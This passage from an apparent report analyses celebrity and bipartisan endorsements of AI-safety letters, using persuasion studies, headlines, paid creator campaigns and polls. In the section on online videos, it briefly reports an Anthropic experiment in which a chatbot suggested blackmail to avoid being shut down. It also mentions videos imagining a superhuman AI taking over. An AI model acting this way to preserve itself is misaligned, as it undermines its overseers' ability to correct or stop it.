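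Field evidence suggests the same. In *The Messenger or the Message*, Arceneaux and Kolodny (2006) observed that campaigns have mostly focused on their core supporters and undecided voters, with whom the effort seems to work. They also ran the Pennsylvania experiment in which a liberal group's endorsement made Republicans less willing to support two Democrats. Their paper on it, *Educating the Least Informed*, addresses a dispute over whether people who know little about politics can use endorsements as a shortcut. Critics say they can't, because they don't know what the endorsing group stands for.

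An endorsement can surprise only readers who know what the endorser usually supports. Most people have never heard of Johnnie Moore, so his name on the 2025 statement would mean nothing to them until someone explained that he is an evangelical leader who advised Trump. Most people have heard of the Sussexes, but few could say which technology bills Prince Harry usually favors, so his support can't seem out of character to them. A reader who dislikes him is irritated by his support and learns nothing from it.

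How strongly people recoil from the other party's cues seems to depend more on their feelings than on their opinions. *Affect or Ideology*, an early working paper, reports that these cues put people off most when they feel much warmer toward their own party than toward the other, and that their position on the left or right made no such difference. A Democrat whose beliefs favor limits on AI could therefore still be put off by Bannon's name.

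Bannon is also known for his views on other issues. *Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024), a study of about 6,500 American adults, tested how much such views affect a speaker's persuasiveness. In the main experiment, participants read an argument for or against joining a Pacific trade treaty, and some also read the speaker's opinion on abortion. Bonomi had asked participants about abortion beforehand, so he knew who agreed with the speaker.

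When readers disagreed with the speaker about abortion, the argument for the trade treaty won 13 percentage points less support than it did alone. Support fell below the level among people who had read nothing. The argument against the treaty also became 20 points less persuasive. But readers who agreed with the speaker about abortion were no more persuaded than those who had read the trade argument alone. Bonomi found a similar but smaller loss of about 8 points when he paired a tax reform with support for banning adoption by transgender people.

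This one-sidedness conflicts with the simplest Bayesian account. Suppose a listener hears a stranger recommend the treaty and puts the chance that it is good at 60 percent. She thinks there is an even chance that he shares her view of abortion. If learning that he doesn't would lower her estimate to 50 percent, then learning that he does must raise it to 70, because her original 60 was an average of the two cases. Bonomi found the fall but not the rise. He suspects that moral disagreement makes people want to distance themselves from the speaker, however reliable they think he is. If he is right, the table of invented figures shows how a careful reader should treat Bannon's signature, but many readers won't treat it that way.

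For the AI letters, this suggests that a divisive signer makes a letter less persuasive to people who reject his politics and no more persuasive to people who share them. He may still be worth including. All of Bonomi's participants read the argument, whereas many of Bannon's listeners would never have heard of the 2025 statement without him. Wider reach, more than persuasion, is the best reason to think that signers from different camps help.

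Bonomi found that readers who favored abortion rights were 11 points less persuaded when a single speaker opposed abortion and supported the treaty. In a follow-up, he told some participants that the trade argument and the opinion on abortion came from two different speakers, and the drop in persuasion disappeared.

A letter with thousands of signers falls somewhere between these two cases. Bannon does endorse the demand, so readers could hold his other opinions against it. But they have little reason to if they think of the statement as Yoshua Bengio's, or as nobody's in particular. They would probably see it that way on the statement's own site, which listed Bengio and Hinton first, but might not under a headline about Harry and Bannon. None of these researchers showed people a list with names from both sides, so we can only guess how many readers look past the name they dislike.

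The 2025 statement at least does not add to the problem, since it is thirty words long and takes no position on any other subject. The 2026 declaration is riskier because each camp will find principles in it that the other favors.

These findings suggest recruiting endorsers who don't provoke strong feelings. Nicholson compared named politicians with party labels and concluded that it was the politicians who polarized opinion. Isakson, who did well in Berinsky's experiment, was a Republican whom few people outside his state had strong feelings about. Moore and Admiral Mullen are more like him than Bannon is. A newspaper can describe them as "a Trump adviser" or "a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs", which surprises readers without reminding them of someone they already dislike. Such descriptions attract fewer headlines, though, which the institute also wanted.

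### Keeping an issue out of party politics

A politically mixed list of signatories could change what people think their opponents believe, even if it changes nobody's mind about superintelligence. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested something close to this in September 2025. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and discuss it briefly with an AI chatbot. They randomly assigned whether the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the participant.

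Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed with them on an issue, talking to a political opponent who agreed reduced the gap in warmth that people felt between the two parties by about 11 percent of its original size. It also made the other party seem much closer to their own view of the issue, but it did not change that view.

That is close to what the institute said it wanted when it spoke of common knowledge. A Republican who privately worries about AI may assume that Democrats worry about something else, and seeing Rice's name on the list could correct that assumption. But when Kim and colleagues questioned people again at least four weeks later, nearly all the effects had disappeared, so one letter in October would not be enough to keep an issue bipartisan until a vote the following summer.

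One effect did last for a month. People who had talked with a member of their own party who disagreed with them still saw that party as further from their own view. This could matter for Republicans who want limits on AI and keep hearing the president's advisers ridicule the idea. They might come to feel that the party has moved away from their view on this issue, though a short talk with a chatbot is weak evidence for that.

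Opposition from party leaders may weaken arguments less than it weakens bare endorsements. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) describes a large survey experiment on 24 policy issues. Participants read messages containing arguments and evidence, and some also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. The leader's opposition did not make participants less receptive to the arguments. Republicans could therefore still be persuaded that superintelligence is dangerous despite White House hostility, if someone gives them reasons. The 2025 statement contains no reasons, so its signers have to give them elsewhere.

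The greater danger to bipartisanship is probably that a single politician becomes closely identified with the cause. Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill to ban superintelligence. If Nicholson's results apply here, Republicans who learn that the ban is Sanders' idea will like it less, and Bannon's support won't reverse that, because people in those experiments did not follow their own side's leaders. The coalition would have to recruit Republican sponsors for such a bill before most voters had heard of it.

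### The other coalition

Legislators have reasons to value a mixed coalition that survey participants don't. A senator can expect fewer attacks for supporting a bill if both unions and evangelical churches back it. She may also hope that the groups have already settled their differences, so that she doesn't have to. But the signers of the 2025 statement had agreed on only one sentence. The backers of the declaration had gone further, but they agreed only with its spirit.

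Another difficulty is that opponents of an AI safety bill can also present themselves as an ideologically diverse coalition. On August 27, 2024, the day before the California Assembly passed SB 1047, eight organizations asked Governor Newsom to veto it. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), they described themselves as coming "from across the ideological spectrum" and united in one belief.

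They argued that the legislature should punish people who misuse AI instead of regulating how companies develop it. They called the bill's catastrophic harms "entirely theoretical", since nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties, and contrasted them with the compliance costs that companies would certainly face. They also pointed out that the bill's cost threshold relied on average cloud prices, which would be hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own prices and discounts. And they complained that legislators had cut CalCompute, a planned public computing service for researchers, down to a feasibility study.

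Their claim to diversity had some basis. R Street and TechFreedom favor free markets, while Chamber of Progress is a center-left technology trade group. But NetChoice represents large internet companies, Engine represents startups, and the Bay Area Council and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group represent employers. Most of the signers either spoke for businesses or opposed heavy regulation on principle, and they would probably have objected to many technology bills, good and bad. They resemble the habitual ally in the earlier example, whose signature means little because he gives it so readily.

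The same test counts against the AI safety side's declaration, because most of its backers had little to lose from rules on AI companies. The 2025 statement does better because its signers included researchers at leading AI companies, which would have had to give up a goal. Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson also signed, and they made their fortunes in business, so they are unlikely to have acted out of hostility to companies. A grudge is a less likely motive for these signers than for Bannon, though their support is less politically surprising than his.

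Political diversity among signers shows that party loyalty alone does not explain the signatures, but it can't show which side of a dispute is right if both sides can assemble people of different politics. The signers may also have something else in common that would have led them to sign even if the demand were a bad one.

Diversity also cannot have decided Newsom's choice, because the coalitions on both sides were mixed. He shared the opponents' worry about innovation, but his main objection, that small models might be dangerous, is not in their letter.

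### How far the parties differ on AI

The value of a bipartisan list also depends on how divided the public already is. On February 19 and 20, 2026, shortly before it released the declaration, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely American voters. It weighted the sample to include roughly equal numbers of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris voters from 2024.

In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), participants chose between two broad visions for AI. In the first, humans stay in charge of AI, society prevents concentrated power and protects children, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the second, AI advances quickly, governments avoid heavy rules, and safety comes mainly from engineering and testing. The first vision won the support of 89 percent of Harris voters and 73 percent of Trump voters. Only 14 percent of Trump voters chose the second.

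A gap of 16 points is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but both figures are large majorities. Neither group had a majority in favor of fast development with little regulation on any of the questions. University of Wisconsin researchers likewise concluded that AI was not yet a polarized issue.

But the institute, which was campaigning for the first vision, wrote the question and included in that vision things that almost everyone likes. A Trump voter who cares about children and chatbots would have chosen it without any opinion on superintelligence. The institute also asked separately about prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and reports that 69 percent of all voters agreed and 9 percent disagreed, without dividing the answers by party. If Trump voters made up about half the sample, then only about 18 percent of them opposed the ban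 even if everyone who disagreed was a Trump voter. The rest agreed or had no firm view, and a party leader could most easily sway those without a firm view.

The sharpest disagreement over AI limits in 2026 seems to be between most voters and the president's advisers, with much less between Republican and Democratic voters. This makes Bannon's signature less surprising than it looked in the headlines, since many Trump voters already favored what he was asking for. The signature may have been more useful to a Republican legislator who wanted to support limits but feared her own voters. The poll could also give her some reassurance, though she would have more reason to trust it if an organization with no stake in the answer had paid for it.

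## How celebrity support can cost a cause credibility

Trivialization makes a cause seem less serious because of who speaks for it or how journalists report their support. Someone can like Prince Harry and still take a cause less seriously because he supports it. She may reason that if AI were really so dangerous, a minister or a physicist would be telling her about it. Her reaction differs from that of a Democrat who is put off by Bannon's name, because it doesn't depend on disliking the endorser.

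The complaint that celebrities trivialize AI safety covers at least four separate claims, which call for different evidence.

| Claim | What would show it to be true |
|---|---|
| Famous names crowd the argument out of the news | News stories about a letter with celebrities explain less than stories about a similar letter without them |
| The cause comes to look like fashion or science fiction | People find a warning less serious when a celebrity gives it than when a scientist does |
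| Talk of superintelligence advertises the companies' products | People think more highly of the products after hearing such warnings, or buy and invest more |
| The endorsements look bought | Organizers paid for them, or audiences trust the cause less once they learn about the money |

As of November 2026, there was no known study that had made these comparisons for an AI letter, so the evidence is indirect.

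### Names and arguments in the headlines

Headlines about the 2025 statement roughly show whether coverage focused on the signatories instead of the argument. The six below come from Gizmodo, Transformer, The Daily Beast, Castanet, Harrison Dupré's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed* and PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond*.

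| Headline | People in it | Demand in it |
|---|---|---|
| Castanet | Prince Harry, Meghan | A ban on developing superintelligence |
| Gizmodo | Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | Opposition to developing it |
| Transformer | Meghan, Steve Bannon, the Pope's AI adviser | A ban |
| Harrison Dupré | Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon | A prohibition on developing it |
| The Daily Beast | The "godfathers of AI" | None, but a warning of extinction |
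| PR Daily | Nobody | None beyond "safeguards" |

Four of the six name someone famous outside AI research, and three of those name a royal. Four of the six state the demand, if Gizmodo's looser wording counts. Only one mentions scientists, by their nickname.

The four headlines that name celebrities are also the only four that state the demand. If names crowded out the message, we would expect those headlines to leave the demand out. A ban takes only a few words to describe, so an editor had room for both the duke's name and his demand. Only The Daily Beast's headline gives a reason for the ban.

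This is a convenience sample of headlines that were easy to find, and a few more could change the result. O'Brien's Associated Press story ran under at least two headlines, both beginning with Harry and Meghan, but it counts once here.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had almost no entertainers among its signers, and the Los Angeles Times, DW and Telecoms.com all put the "risk of extinction" in their headlines about it. But the statement was a single sentence about extinction, so journalists had little else to report. The pause letter earlier that year asked for a policy, as the 2025 statement did, and Kahn's headline about it led with Elon Musk and Wozniak. If Harry had not signed the 2025 statement, its headlines might just have named Wozniak more often.

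The articles themselves were more informative. Castanet printed all thirty words of the statement, listed the dangers named in its preamble and quoted Russell's defense of it. Harrison Dupré quoted Bengio on the need for systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". Neither the articles nor the statement explains how a machine could escape human control.

The evidence supports only a narrow version of the claim. Most of these headlines named celebrities instead of scientists, so someone who read only the headline would know that Harry wanted a ban but not that Hinton did. That is a real problem for a campaign whose celebrities are supposed to direct people to the experts, although the famous names did not hide what the signers were asking for.

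### Fashion and science fiction

The coalition against SB 1047 had called the danger from AI theoretical, and Newsom had raised the same doubt, before Mark Hamill signed a letter about it. His signature does invite jokes about the letter, because he played Luke Skywalker.

The dangers of advanced AI remind people of films, whoever raises them. Harrison Dupré called superintelligence "a lofty, scifi-esque vision for AI's future" and noted that some experts thought it impossible or a long way off. She objected to the idea itself, and would have done so even if all the signatories had been computer scientists. No celebrity was involved when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, but Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, still remarked that *Terminator 2* had presented the same idea in 1991.

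Online video makers have given critics better material. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, describes a video by Drew Spartz, whose YouTube channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers. He made it about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first, but drew 10 million views after Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper.

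The new title had some basis in the research, but a viewer who later reads about the experiment may feel that Spartz tricked him into watching. Spartz has since turned to narrative videos, some of which imagine how a superhuman AI could take over the world. He says storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group, has worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

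Advocates reply that the careful version reaches nobody. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, told a group of creators in Berkeley that the field's technical terms "don't mean anything" to most people. When he tells strangers in bars and airports that "we might all die", they ask him to explain. He is probably right about the jargon, but people can leave it out without adding a murder. And a stranger who asks a follow-up question is curious, but not necessarily convinced.

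Some advocates would open with something other than extinction risk. One post on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

Campaigners who exaggerate also lose the support of experts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that humanity is in imminent danger. The newspaper cites no survey for this, and it would not undermine the 2025 statement anyway, because someone can favor a ban without thinking the danger is imminent. A creator who tells viewers that they are about to die is claiming much more than what Bengio and the duke signed.

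The charge of fashion fits some of the Center for AI Safety's recent work. In September 2026, the center and HiiiWAV, a creative technology incubator in Oakland, announced a contest for songs about life with AI. The rapper P-Lo, other musicians and the center's staff judged the entries, and finalists performed on October 3 with the rapper E-40's band. The center advertised $25,000 in prizes, but the three it lists total $24,000. The winner was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. The runner-up was about handing more and more of one's life over to AI, and only the third-place song was about building something that people can no longer control.

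HiiiWAV's co-founder, Bosko Kante, said that an audience who had never read a safety report "understood exactly what's at stake". Nobody seems to have asked the audience what they understood, and someone who had heard the winning song might well have said that art was at stake.

From October 6 to 8, the center co-hosted an invitation-only retreat in Los Angeles for actors, digital creators, philanthropists and media executives. Its partner, With Good Neighbors, spoke of "cultural tastemakers who are committing capital", a phrase skeptics could easily use against the center. But such events are meant to recruit people who can reach audiences, and the center kept publishing technical work and policy analysis.

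If celebrities supported AI safety only because it was fashionable, they would probably lose interest after signing once. Joseph Gordon-Levitt was still giving interviews on the subject two years after SB 1047, but there is no record of whether most of the others stayed involved. The claim that famous supporters make AI risk look more like science fiction remains unproven. The case against sensational videos is stronger, though it also rests on no measurement of what viewers thought afterward.

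### Does the warning sell the product?

Critics first accused AI executives of using talk of doom as marketing, and they now say the same of people with nothing to sell. A blogger who writes as fromjason complained that Hank Green, an author and science presenter on YouTube, had promoted a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI extinction for many years, in an hour-long video. The blogger thought Green's next video sounded like the talking points that Altman and other executives give Congress. He called such rhetoric "an obvious regulatory-capture strategy", meaning that the companies want rules that would kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

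Green's similarity to Altman in what he said is weak evidence that he was serving Altman, because people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Harrison Dupré more carefully noted that the 2025 statement treats superintelligence as an achievable goal. A duke who warns that companies may soon build something better than all humans at nearly everything is repeating what those companies tell investors, which gives them free publicity. Companies do inflate their achievements. Castanet reported that mathematicians had recently ridiculed OpenAI after one of its researchers claimed that ChatGPT had solved open problems, when it had only found and summarized answers already online.

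Tegmark conceded that there was hype and advised investors to be careful, but he did not concede that progress was slow. Russell defended the statement by citing the developers' own view of the danger. That defense is open to the critics' objection, because a company that exaggerates what its product can do may exaggerate the danger too. Russell had better evidence in the technical reasons for concern that he, Bengio and Hinton have themselves, which do not depend on what a company says about itself.

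The statement would also be a strange advertisement, since it asks governments to forbid what it supposedly promotes, and Altman and Amodei did not sign it. This doesn't refute the theory, because an advertisement can work even if the ban never comes. But the industry's spending suggests that it does not see the warnings as free publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs (political funds that can raise unlimited money) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump have attacked the AI safety community as "doomers", accusing it of holding America back and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed incendiary rhetoric from doomers for a firebomb attack on Altman's home.

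Mowshowitz offers another reply in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He says that AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction and that the most worried employees keep resigning so they can speak, which makes little sense if the companies want the message to spread. His premise is only partly true. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

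Altman's involvement is the best evidence that a company can see an advantage in such demands. The advantage need not involve sales. A company in the lead may welcome a slowdown that also applies to its rivals, and an executive who has just alarmed the public may want to look responsible. Altman may also have been worried. He helped with a petition in which employees of his own industry ask for the means to slow down, not for a ban.

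Critics of the celebrity letters have not supported the marketing theory with evidence that subscriptions or investment rose after a letter, or with an experiment in which people who read one thought better of ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2025 statement, denies that advocates are trying to help the companies, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety may be "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt them much. That criticism applies better to the 2023 statement that executives signed than to a ban.

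Critics also say that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harm that AI already does. Harrison Dupré objected that the 2025 statement leaves out the effects of today's chatbots and image generators on schools, the reliability of the web and some users' mental health. Cheng thought the debate about extinction "misses the point", which for him was oversight of the companies that build the models. His argument applies better to Coxon's warning than to the Hollywood letter, whose signers were asking for that kind of oversight.

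Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarized the field. She said policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, while the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. She was speaking of the rival camps in general. Most of the people who have made this charge against the celebrity campaigns seem to be journalists and bloggers, not AI researchers.

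The charge of distraction is true only if legislators are doing less about present harm than they otherwise would. California in September 2024 is a counterexample, though only one. The actors' union had recently taken an interest in bioweapons, but it still won protection for its members' likenesses, while the bill on catastrophic risks failed.

### Creators for hire

Green made an hour-long video, but he has also taken money. An endorsement can be bought, or it can look bought because the people involved have paid each other for something else. A paid endorsement is weak evidence if the endorser would have praised any sponsor. It can still give people information they would not otherwise get, provided they know who paid.

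AI safety groups turned to online creators because their own videos had almost no audience. In 2025 and early 2026, the videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel drew a combined total of just over 8,000 views. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of Green's program *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media program in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month.

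The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks on the condition that 60 percent of their content concerned AI's effects on society. The subject could be workplace automation or catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mainly posts about AI and jobs for an audience that is about 70 percent women, many of them in Africa and the African diaspora. Few of those viewers would have come across the 2025 statement on their own.

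The groups tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI, so in many cases the interest probably came before the money. After Hank Green's channel *SciShow* ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, he said in a statement that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to his unsponsored interviews with people of differing views, including critics of the companies' hype. ControlAI had evidently not bought his opinion, but a viewer could easily have assumed that he shared his sponsor's fears, so a sponsored video is a poor guide to what its presenter believes.

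The Philadelphia Inquirer does not describe how the creators labeled their paid videos. No federal rule requires creators to disclose payment for political posts, as Los Angeles Times' *As influencers rise in politics, some call for tighter regulations on payments* (2026) explains. California is one of the few places with such a rule. A 2023 law there requires influencers to state that a post is sponsored and who paid for it, and requires political groups to tell the people they hire about the requirement. The law was little used until 2026, when rivals exchanged complaints over creators who had taken undisclosed payments from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor. It isn't clear that such a law would cover a science video that supports no candidate.

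Saurav Ghosh, a former enforcement attorney at the Federal Election Commission, told the newspaper that the trouble with a paid post is that "it doesn't look like an ad", so viewers aren't skeptical. Creators are persuasive because they seem to be talking to viewers as friends. Clearly labeling a post as paid may weaken that effect, but omitting the label can hurt campaigners much more when someone discovers the payment.

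The AI industry and its allies also pay creators, apparently less openly. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, found more than 80 influencers on X who had "likely been paid" to promote articles that mostly favored the industry and sometimes attacked "doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. One named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, is an AI safety watchdog, so it has a side in the dispute. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the posts.

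IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes earlier WIRED reporting that creators were offered thousands of dollars per video for talking points about China. Some creators labeled their posts as advertisements without making clear who had funded them. Companies pay far more to promote their products. Aftermath cites a CNBC report, based on one unnamed source, that puts partnerships of several months with Microsoft or Google at $400,000 to $600,000. One such deal would equal four to six months of the Future of Life Institute's budget for creators.

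The safety groups' payments may still be harmful, but all of this makes them a weak explanation for public opinion. In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". Fortune (2025) reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or moratoriums and traces much of their money to a small circle of donors.

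The donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade, but until recently most of it went to persuading universities, governments and AI companies, and little of it reached the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. If the donors had manufactured the public's fears, existential risk would surely rank higher, because that is the fear they were paying to spread.

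The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* extends the charge to the events of summer 2026, including the employees' petition. It traces careers, donations and friendships between the people involved. These links show that they knew one another and sometimes shared funders, which is normal in a small field, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance. The article also describes Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, whose president is Max Tegmark. Sacks thinks the warnings hurt AI companies, while the critics who call them marketing think they help, so they can't both be right about the industry as a whole.

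### Team Human

On October 3, 2026, online creators launched their own campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. They are asking visitors to sign a short statement that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it. The statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, who put "murder" in his title. The Center for AI Safety supports the campaign and has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

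More than 60 creators lead it, including Mark Rober, Rebecca Zamolo and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Many of them made videos about why they joined. That should help the message spread, because in the Indonesian vaccination campaign people reacted most to messages that a celebrity seemed to have written.

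The campaign advertises its creators' "300M+ subscribers". Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology site, points out that this is a total of subscriptions, not people or signatures. Someone who follows Rober, Kurzgesagt and the gaming channel Preston is counted three times, even if they stopped watching years ago or disagree with the campaign. Rober alone has 83.1 million subscriptions, more than a quarter of the total, and the five largest channels have over half. The figure is a reasonable upper limit on how many subscribers the videos could reach, but it doesn't measure how many agree with the campaign.

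That matters because the campaign itself argues that governments "won't act without seeing how much the public cares". A congressman can learn that from signatures in his district, but not from Rober's subscriber count. The form asks for a postal code so that the campaign can send him each signature from his district.

The site also carelessly says that Team Human joins "hundreds of Nobel Prize winners, AI experts, and heads of state" who want no smarter-than-human AI until it is safe, and links to the 2025 statement. A hurried reader will think hundreds of laureates signed it. The Future of Life Institute claimed eight at the end of October 2025, and the best-known head of state on the list, Mary Robinson, is no longer in office. The list was impressive enough without exaggeration, and a hostile journalist could check it in a few minutes.

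Team Human demands "one thing", a slowdown, but its plan has several parts. Governments would track specialized AI chips, restrict when and how companies build new systems, and set up an international inspectorate modeled on the one for nuclear energy. The plan is more specific about enforcement than the 2025 statement, but does not explain how the United States and China would come to agree.

The creators' reasons are as varied as those of earlier signers. Joseph's Machines, a channel with 7.7 million subscribers, cites the Hugging Face incident. Lindsay Nikole signed out of concern for the environment and critical thinking, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. The site lists scams, deepfakes and artists who compete with copies of themselves before human extinction, so critics can't fairly accuse the organizers of ignoring present harm. But existing models can produce misinformation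 and deepfakes, and would continue to do so during a slowdown. Viewers who sign because of these harms may be disappointed even if the campaign fully succeeds.

Team Human says that no creator took money for signing. According to Diario TI, it also acknowledges that the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which their makers must identify as sponsored. The distinction is sound, since a creator can sign out of conviction and then accept money to make a video. Viewers may find it less convincing, because the Center will also take the signatures to Congress. A public list of the sponsored videos and the amounts paid would let viewers judge for themselves.

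Of the four claims, the one about money has the strongest evidence, but critics suggest more than that evidence supports. Safety groups have paid creators to cover AI risk, which could make unpaid support look suspect too. There is no evidence that anyone paid for a signature on the Hollywood letter, the 2025 statement or Team Human's petition.

The signatures had apparently not reached lawmakers by late November 2026. On October 6, Diario TI reported that delivery was promised for the autumn, and a Center for AI Safety press release two days later still described it as upcoming. No issue of the center's *AI Safety Newsletter* up to November 24 announces a delivery in its title, though a small ceremony might not have been mentioned there.

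## Opinion, attention and law after the letters

People who disagree about the celebrity coalitions should expect different evidence. If the coalitions widened support, polls, public attention or political backing should have shifted after October 2025, especially among the signers' followers, such as Bannon's and Beck's listeners. If they trivialized the cause, Americans should have started to take warnings about AI less seriously, or to trust the people giving them less. If the celebrities were only joining a majority, support for limits should have been high before they signed. More than one of these could be true, since a letter might leave public opinion unchanged and still convince a congressman that his voters already agreed with him.

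### Opinion before the 2025 statement

Most Americans wanted slower AI long before Prince Harry asked for it. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a 2023 survey of 1,001 people that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation. In it, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), 77 percent said businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress. (Few people will tell a pollster that they would prefer to get it wrong.)

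A survey by the polling company Verasight provides a better baseline, because Verasight paid for it and asked about something close to superintelligence. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 percent of the 1,509 adults surveyed favored a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, while 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were unsure. The interviews ended on August 4, 2025, eleven weeks before the statement.

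The Future of Life Institute released its own poll with the statement. The consultancy Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5, before the launch, so the results can't show any effect of the signatures. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Five percent wanted it as quickly as possible, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI.

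The 64 percent combines two positions. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 30 percent of adults favored a permanent ban, which leaves about 34 percent for the conditional ban that the statement's signers proposed. Hardin's press release merged the two groups and described all of them as wanting scientific agreement first.

The institute presented the 5 percent as the only supporters of the status quo, and Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His claim goes beyond the data, because the 95 percent includes everyone who was content with business as usual, was torn or didn't know. Bryson Gillette counted 16 percent of adults as "bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that also includes people content to let companies develop it through normal business processes, and another 16 percent as ambiguous.

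Respondents also seem to have agreed with much of what they read. Among those who knew least about AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 39 percent of that group also supported unrestricted development. When people rated reasons not to build superhuman AI, 23 percent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few may have believed that, but most probably meant that extinction is bad.

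These flaws make the exact percentages doubtful. But the general finding that a majority already agreed with the signers of the 2025 statement still holds, because Verasight, which had no campaign to promote, had found similar support two months earlier.

### Similar numbers, different questions

Later polls on the same subject produced similar totals. In one, the Future of Life Institute's survey of February 2026, 69 percent backed a prohibition, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The institute had announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation ten days before the interviews, so it was not relying only on famous signers to influence opinion.

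In September, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans. The site does not name a sponsor for the poll.

| Source | When | What people were asked about | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
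| Verasight | July–August 2025 | A temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans, until regulations are stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | No superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever | 64% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute | February 2026 | Prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe | 69% | 9% |
| Common Dreams | September 2026 | Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence permanently | 68% | 25% |

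The polls in the table do not establish a trend in opinion, because the pollsters asked different questions of different groups. Support is five points higher after the statement in the middle two rows, and opposition nearly triples between the last two, but two of the pollsters interviewed adults and two interviewed likely voters. A permanent ban is also a larger demand than a temporary pause, and the ban was by then a named politician's bill, which gives opponents more to object to.

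Support depends even more on the alternatives offered than on the wording of the demand. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* polled 1,007 likely voters using forced choices. Between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent no regulation. Between mandatory safety standards and a ban on more powerful systems, 66 percent chose the standards and only 21 percent the ban.

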